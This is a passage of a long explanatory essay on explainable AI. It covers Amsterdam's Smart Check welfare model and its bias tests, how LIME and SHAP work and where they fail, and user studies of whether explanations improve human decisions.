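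Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought the project had "unfixable" problems. Elected councillors had little chance to object, since the city told them about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

### The bias tests

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Whether the model was fair depended on how one counted its errors. Lighthouse Reports gives the following figures for the original model.

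| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women.

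The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training examples. They gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality whose cases had merited investigation and to other applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

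Evening out wrong flags across the two groups of applicants widened the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong. Suppose the city had changed the share of applicants wrongly flagged to 15% in both groups without changing how many people the model flagged. Wrong flags would then make up 43% of all flags on Dutch applicants (15 divided by 34.58) and 28% of those on non-Dutch applicants (15 divided by 53.04), so the gap in the table's last row would grow from 6 percentage points to 15. The real correction also changed who was flagged, but Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not tested.

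De Zwart had warned the city that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that nobody would notice unless they thought to check.

### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children also fared worse than those without.

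Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. A model trained on cases where more than half deserved investigation will overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the other results. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to the Lighthouse Reports methodology, the model fully replaced the usual screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants.

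The pilot figures come from the journalists' analysis, not from a city report. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first its authors know of. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

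In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

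### Two readings of the failure

Smart Check can count as a success for openness. For Jacovi and Miller, the goal of explainable AI includes reducing unwarranted trust in a model, and in this case that happened within months. The childcare model, by contrast, had been in use for about five years when the scandal became public. Amsterdam had also said in advance that it was counting on Smart Check to outperform caseworkers and spread wrong flags evenly. When it did neither, officials could not easily claim that it had worked.

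But the model's readable form seems to have contributed little to this. The city found the bias by counting errors in each group, which requires only the model's flags, the results of the investigations and some personal details. It could have done the same with a neural network. A doctor could see from the pneumonia model's asthma graph that something was wrong, but Smart Check had no graph for nationality because nationality was not an input. The useful kinds of openness were the city's tests and its willingness to let outsiders repeat them. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once.

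The official disclosure was much less informative. The Dutch register lists over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 organisations, and Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) describes Amsterdam as a frontrunner. Yet the city's entry on Smart Check, last edited in September 2025, contains no pilot results. It marks the model as out of use but still lists better judgement of applications than staff and more equal treatment of most groups as advantages. Someone who relied on the register alone would trust the model more than they should.

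On a less favourable reading, explaining the model did not address the critics' objection. In 2021 Amnesty International had called for an end to black-box systems in welfare-fraud detection, for a public register and for impact assessments. Smart Check went a long way towards meeting those demands, but the objections continued. The Pulitzer Center article describes Amnesty, de Zwart and some welfare recipients as opposing any use of AI by public bodies for such decisions. Amnesty International Australia has since promoted a report with legal and scientific arguments for contesting risk profiling by states. De Zwart doubts that a government may legitimately use data on people's past to judge what they will do next, and an accurate explanation of the model cannot resolve that doubt.

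De Koning believed the Participation Council would never have accepted Smart Check, whatever the results. If so, the council's distrust did not depend on how well the model worked. The distrust could still be rational, because the council was judging the city's right to score people as well as the quality of the scores. The council was also concerned that the model might discriminate, and the pilot confirmed that it did. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing it.

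The pilot also supports the critics, because the new bias appeared only when the model was affecting real applicants, after tests on old applications had looked good. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Openness allowed Amsterdam to stop early, but some people had already gone through needless investigations.

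The critics' case is weaker on what should replace the model. In October 2023 the city government wrote that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, and cited cars that scan for unpaid parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). It has given them up for welfare applications, and caseworkers again decide whom to investigate. The caseworkers also judge applicants on incomplete evidence, and by the city's own test they are biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city returned to caseworkers without correcting that bias. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

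## A wolf classifier explained from the outside

Amsterdam could use a readable model because it had only 15 inputs for each applicant. A program that sorts photographs takes in many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a person. Researchers often try to explain such a program from the outside, leaving it unchanged while they vary the input and see how the output changes.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

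Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

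The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the parts behind each prediction, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

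| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Since the classifier was bad, the fall in trust counts as a success by Jacovi and Miller's standard, but the evidence is weak. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Some students may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The students never saw a good classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations would have preserved deserved trust.

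### How LIME works

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the same paper introduced. LIME is local because it describes the model only near one input, and model-agnostic because it needs only the model's outputs. It explains the classification of a photograph in five steps.

1. The software divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
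3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the patches that are visible. This simple model may use only a few patches, and its scores for them are the explanation.

If the "wolf" output drops whenever the software removes the snow from a copy, but hardly changes when it removes the dog's head, the snow gets a high score and the head a low one. For text, the software removes words instead of patches.

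In mathematical terms, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where

- f is the classifier, and g is a candidate from G, the set of simple models;
- z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of patches visible in it;
- πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy, which shrinks as its distance from x grows;
- L is therefore the weighted error that g makes when it imitates f;
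- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which here rules out any g that uses more than a set number of patches.

The formula selects the simple model that best imitates the classifier near x. It uses no information about how the classifier computes its output.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Users of LIME have to choose how fast the weights shrink with distance, and the scores depend on that choice. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which derives its scores from a few stated principles. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

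Suppose a photograph has only two patches, A (the snow) and B (the animal's face), and the "wolf" output depends on which of them are visible.

| Visible patches | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Together the patches raise the output by 0.6, but each one's share depends on which appears first. If A comes first, it adds 0.3 and B then adds another 0.3. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.5. SHAP averages each patch's contribution over the two orders, so A receives (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4 and B receives (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

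For any number of inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the output when the inputs in S are already present. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this one has all three of these properties. First, the baseline and the scores add up to the model's output, which here is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. Second, an absent input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score does not fall.

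LIME also produces a sum of scores but lacks some of these properties. In the example, suppose LIME weights the original at 1, each copy with one grey patch at 0.5, and the copy with two grey patches at 0.06. The best fit then scores A at 0.47 and B at 0.27. Both methods rank the snow first but give different scores for the same output of the same model.

The three properties do not define what it means to run a model "without" an input. A loan model cannot process an applicant with no income field, so SHAP averages the output over the values the missing inputs might take. The software usually simplifies this by treating inputs as independent, which can produce combinations no real applicant has, such as a high salary and no income tax. It also has to estimate the scores from a sample of the possible sets S, because a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion of them.

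### Tests of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models they could check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME found more than 90% of the words the models had used. Nobody has a similar list of the features that a large neural network uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the pixels most relevant to a classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo and his colleagues damaged the classifier and checked whether the map changed.

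One test replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. Another trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The new network memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. A faithful map of either altered network should look very different from a map of the original network.

When the network's parameters were randomized, the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method that highlights broader regions, changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map of a bird with random parameters as with intact ones. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. People find such maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like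 a sensible reason to answer "bird".

Some methods had mixed results. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the bird after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, changed almost at once. An engineer who only looked at the maps could have missed that change.

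These tests resemble the experiment Jacovi and his co-authors propose for checking whether trust is warranted. If the map stays the same when the model breaks, trust based on the map cannot fall in response.

A method that fails the tests may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the images and the task. In its experiments on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it.

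### Explanations that contradict each other

The choice of explanation method matters if methods differ in faithfulness. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

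One data scientist described a refused loan. According to one explanation method, a past bankruptcy had made refusal more likely, but according to another it had made refusal less likely. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. Both methods were explaining the same model, so this trust depended on the explanation software and was unwarranted in Jacovi's sense.

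Krishna and colleagues turned such complaints into measures of how far two explanations agree. The simplest is the share of top features that the explanations have in common, so two lists of five features that share three have an agreement of 0.6. Others compare the order of the features and the direction of their effects. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and a range of models, and found frequent disagreement for every type of model and data.

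They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Differences like the one between 0.47 and 0.4 are harmless, and 24 of the 25 interviewees did not regard different numbers as disagreement. But when two explanations give bankruptcy effects in opposite directions, at least one will mislead a reader who wants to know whether it hurt the applicant.

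*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

### What a score cannot establish

The translator from the loan example may want to know whether paying off some debt would lower her estimated risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, the score for debts can fail to tell her this.

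The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact, each gets the score it would get alone.

Suppose the bank's model uses only debts, its average estimate is 15% and the translator's is 23%. Completeness then requires the score for debts to be 8 percentage points. The score would be the same whether a further €1,000 of debt raised or lowered her estimate, because it compares her with the average applicant. She wants to know how a small change in her own debts would affect her estimate. An applicant whose estimate equals the average would get a score of zero, even if a small change in debt would move the estimate sharply.

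The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose somebody uses the scores to decide whether an input pushes the output up or down. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the person gets each of the two cases right, measured on the models where the person does worst. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, for a total of 1. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that no rule based only on the scores can guarantee a total above 1. The result holds for models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as most neural networks are, but not for linear models, where the scores do give the right direction.

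A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for most real models, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with how the networks' outputs changed when the inputs did. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image result doesn't carry over directly to LIME's explanations of the wolf photographs, because the tests scored single pixels and those explanations used whole patches.

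Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the patient survival results. The rule may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone do not establish this.

Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the outputs. Suppose somebody wants to know whether an input matters near its present value. With n runs at random nearby values, the chance of detecting an effect is at least

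1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the input may move, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when inputs may act together, and for ten inputs the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. For the translator's single question about her debts, the bank could simply enter a lower figure and rerun the model.

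Feature rankings have a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every input in order). Salary and income tax, for example, carry nearly the same information, so one accurate loan model may rely on salary and another, equally accurate, on tax. If the bank retrains and gets the second model, a faithful ranking has to change, while a stable one is wrong about one of the two models. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. Software has checked the proof, so the logic is probably sound, but a bank still has to decide which of the three properties it can give up.

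### Innocent explanations of a biased model

The explanations so far have gone wrong by accident, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also make them go wrong on purpose. They built racist classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked innocent, and demonstrated this on several real datasets, including the records used to study COMPAS. Rudin had warned of the opposite error, that an approximation of COMPAS might wrongly suggest that it used race.

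This matters most when the person who supplies the explanation has something to hide. A regulator who accepts a company's LIME output as proof of fairness is in a much weaker position than an engineer who runs LIME on her own model, because the engineer has no reason to trick herself.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further and argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning treats groups equally, even if nobody is cheating. In their example, two loan applicants who are identical except for their group both get the loan, so their outcomes show no disparity. But the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt, which could lead it to reject a more indebted member of the same group. Amsterdam's tests, which counted wrong flags in each group, could have missed such a pattern. An attribution might reveal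 it, but if Popoola and Sheppard are right, an attribution that shows no difference doesn't prove that none exists.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The case for explanation assumes that people who know the reasons for a decision can contest it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that an explanation makes a decision contestable if it gives the affected person a basis for demanding that the decision be reversed. The person only needs evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review.

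*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person cannot genuinely challenge a decision using a post-hoc explanation. The paper says the person must be able to examine the reasoning that produced the decision and identify a specific point of disagreement, but a post-hoc explanation has no formal relationship to that reasoning. It adds that two nearly identical applicants can receive the same prediction with very different explanations.

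The objection is right about the reasoning, but the translator may not need to know it. Suppose an attribution gives a high score to a period of unemployment, but she was never unemployed. Her accounts prove that the bank's record is wrong, whether or not the attribution was faithful. If it was unfaithful and the entry had no effect, the bank will find out when it corrects the record and reruns the model. The explanation was useful because it directed her to something she could check independently.

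Getting a review is easier than showing that the refusal was a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of challenge, and the higher ones give stronger grounds for overturning a decision. At the highest level, the applicant shows that the decision was wrong about the actual outcome, for example because she would have repaid the loan. One level down, she shows that her data warranted a different decision. The paper argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the two lower levels. An odd attribution may therefore suggest that the model has a fault without showing that this applicant should have got the loan.

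Other evidence, such as an incorrect entry in the file, can help an applicant more than an explanation can. Another example is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person, as the pneumonia models did about many of the patients who died. If the bank ran five equally accurate models on the translator's file and three accepted her, she could argue that her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model, without needing an explanation of any of the five.

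### Finding faults

Explanations too weak to justify a decision can still help developers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but on only 57.3% of websites about the same subjects. LIME's explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

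The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second version. Accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out messages but rose to 69.0% on the websites. As with the asthma rule, the held-out data had the same fault as the training data and so favoured the worse model. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two versions, and most picked the one that did better on the websites. Most also chose correctly with a cruder explanation method, although more did so with LIME.

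In a further experiment, crowd workers read explanations of the worse classifier and deleted words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on the websites, which the workers had never seen. Later experiments have tested whether explanations also help people who must decide on individual cases.

An unreliable explanation can still be useful to a developer because she can check what it suggests. If LIME highlights snow, she can collect photographs of wolves on grass and count the errors. If the lead is false, she loses some time. Someone who wants to certify a model needs assurance that it has no serious fault, and an explanation that shows no fault is weak evidence of that, even for a developer. Bilodeau and his co-authors found that SHAP performed close to guessing on two tasks, one of which was spotting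 inputs that a model should ignore.

Even severe critics such as Afroogh and colleagues accept that these tools help with debugging. They object to trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models. Like Rudin, they argue that no post-hoc explanation can match an opaque model completely. But LIME is designed to match the model only near one input. Its explanation could be faithful there even if the rest of the model remained unreadable, though the user would still need a test to know whether it was.

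The form of a fault also affects whether a developer finds it. Snow occupies particular patches of a photograph, so greying out those patches reveals that the classifier relies on it. Ribeiro and his co-authors mention a classifier that labels a picture "retro" because of its sepia tint. The tint covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can represent it. The developer would have to change the tint itself, which she is unlikely to try unless she already suspects it.

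## Tests of whether explanations improve people's decisions

The US defence agency DARPA ran its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Earlier expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists, were readable but could do much less than the opaque models that followed. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, quote DARPA's aim of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. DARPA expected those users to include soldiers working with AI "partners".

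A soldier or a doctor must accept or reject the system's advice on a single case, often with little time, whereas a developer can follow up a suspicious explanation with more tests.

DARPA's aim assumes that an explanation gives the user a mental model, her working picture of how the system behaves. A good mental model should then let her tell where the system is likely to be right, so she trusts it there and overrules it elsewhere. Either step can fail. She may misunderstand the explanation, or understand it without knowing whether the reasons are good. She may even see that they are bad and follow the advice anyway, because she is unsure of her own judgement.

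Researchers have put much more effort into producing explanations than into testing this chain. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual explanation method include any test with users. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted their explanations into seven levels, from basic surface features to interactive adaptation, which does most to help people make sense of a system. Most systems were at the lower levels or were not interactive.

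Hoffman's review suggests that the explanations were too shallow to support well-founded trust. But researchers can only find out how people use an explanation by giving it to some people and not others, then counting each group's right and wrong decisions.

### Clinicians with a biased assistant

US regulators had called for medical AI to show its logic so that clinicians could review it. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether this would protect patients from a biased model, in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

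According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinician judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The first two cases came without AI and provided a baseline. The next six came with an AI model's rating for each disease, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

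Researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the AI's ratings and 226 to also see an explanation. The explanation was a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray the rating was based on. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. That model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

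Without AI, the clinicians were right in about 73% of their judgements. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, accuracy therefore fell to about 62% without explanations and 64% with them. Without explanations, most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the odd heat maps and ignore the model's ratings. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations it considered obvious, but they had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance.

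If these figures held in a real hospital, AI ratings without heat maps would lower overall accuracy once a biased model handled more than about 20% of cases. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. But the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, so the 33% figure may be partly due to chance.

Unfaithful explanations do not seem to be the cause, because the heat maps pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray and the models were using irrelevant information. Most of the graduate students in the wolf experiment spotted a similar fault when the explanations highlighted snow. But the students had studied machine learning and only had to judge the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient, using the classifier as one of several sources of information.

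Snow is also easier to interpret than a bright patch on an X-ray. A heat map marks a place but doesn't show what the model found there. A patch over the spine might mean that the model used bone density to estimate age, but a clinician has to work that out. The pneumonia model's asthma graph was much easier to interpret because it labeled the input and showed whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk.

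The experiment was a web survey in which a wrong answer harmed nobody, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Specialists who work with images every day might have read the heat maps better. Even so, the participants were the kind of clinicians who would use such a tool to choose treatments.

Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' average balanced accuracy, which gives patients with and without melanoma equal weight, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain, although it made the clinicians more trusting and more confident.

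### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Heat maps are crude explanations, so a readable model might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results.

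In the first experiment, some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight items in the apartment's description. Every participant with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. The numbers were the model itself, so participants who saw them had a fully faithful explanation.

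For each new apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. Ten of the apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who could see how the two-input model worked were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people using the opaque eight-input model followed theirs, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its mistake.

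This display helped people predict the model but made its errors harder to catch. Advocates of explanation often expect explanations to help with both.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The note identified cases that needed a closer look but did not describe the model. Among people who saw it, the disadvantage of the visible model almost disappeared.

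Treating a patient is very different from judging an apartment for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and an expert who used the same readable model for years might learn not to be distracted by its numbers. The clinicians who examined the pneumonia model's graphs were looking for faults in the model, which is a different task from using it to make decisions. A hospital can have a few experts correct a readable model in advance, then show the doctors on the ward much less of it.

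### How trust can rise without better decisions

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan officer yes-or-no advice on 100 applications and is right about 80. Without explanations, she accepts the advice in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right and 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. With explanations, she finds the model more convincing and accepts more of both the right and the wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
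|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Advice accepted, out of 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

Since there are only two possible answers, she decides correctly whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Without explanations that makes 70 + 12 = 82 correct decisions, and with them 76 + 6 = 82. In general,

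change in correct decisions = extra right advice accepted − extra wrong advice accepted

and here both terms are 6.

The officer now follows the model's advice in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong (70%), up from 8 (40%). When the advice is right, she follows it 95% of the time, up from 88%. This rise is much smaller in percentage terms because there are four times as many cases with right advice. She also trusts the model more and agrees with it more often, so a bank that measured only trust or agreement would think the explanations had worked.

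The two sets of 82 decisions are also not equally good if some mistakes matter more than others. Afterwards, she rejected right advice less often (four times, down from ten) but accepted wrong advice more often (fourteen times, up from eight). A bank that introduced human review mainly to catch the model's errors would be worse off.

An experiment has to measure separately how people respond to right and wrong advice, and it needs enough wrong advice to do so. If the model is right 99 times out of 100, a study with ten cases per person will make almost any increase in trust look beneficial.

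### What a correlation with trust shows

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability and trust, selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the differences in trust (0.196 squared).

The results behind the pooled number vary widely, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. One project they discuss built a tool in Vienna to show people their carbon footprint. Participants liked the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers, not a company, had made it.

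Even a strong correlation would not show that the trust was warranted, because people might trust the model just as much if it got worse. The loan officer in the example would strengthen the correlation even though explanations did not improve her decisions. The students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier after learning of a real flaw in it would weaken the correlation.

The way researchers measure trust makes this harder to resolve. Sixty of the 90 studies used questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis also distinguish two kinds of trust but count them together. The first comes from giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide, and the second from showing them selected information to make them trust the system. A company's advertising could raise the second kind.

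### Explanations that answer questions

Hoffman's review suggests that explanations could be improved by letting people interact with them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant decided on ten applications. After each decision, the AI gave its advice, which was right 70% of the time, and the participant could change the decision.

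One group received the advice alone. A second could open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details. A third got the same explanations through a chat with fixed options. A fourth used a version of this chat that prompted them to compare the explanations with their own initial reasons. The last group could type questions to an assistant that used GPT-4, an early large language model.

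The table gives the average results. The last two columns cover only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. "Switched when wrong" is how often participants who started with the wrong answer adopted the AI's right one. "Stayed when right" is how often participants who started with the right answer kept it when the AI's advice was wrong.

| Group | Correct decisions | Switched when wrong | Stayed when right |
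|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Chat with fixed options | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Chat with prompts to compare | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a right answer. Only the chat with fixed options significantly increased switching from a wrong answer to a right one, and the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. The explanations moved people towards the AI whether it was right or wrong, which is close to the pattern in the loan officer's table.

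The most fluent explanations caused the largest drop in people's willingness to keep a right answer. They also took the most time, an average of 62 minutes per participant compared with 22 for advice alone. He and colleagues suggest that the cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. On this account, a smooth conversation makes the AI seem more capable and its reasons seem better. The results are consistent with this idea but do not rule out other causes, such as fatigue.

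Participants with the GPT-4 assistant were also worse at naming the inputs that affected the model's output. That result deserves some caution because the researchers judged the answers against SHAP rankings, which can be a poor guide to what a model does.

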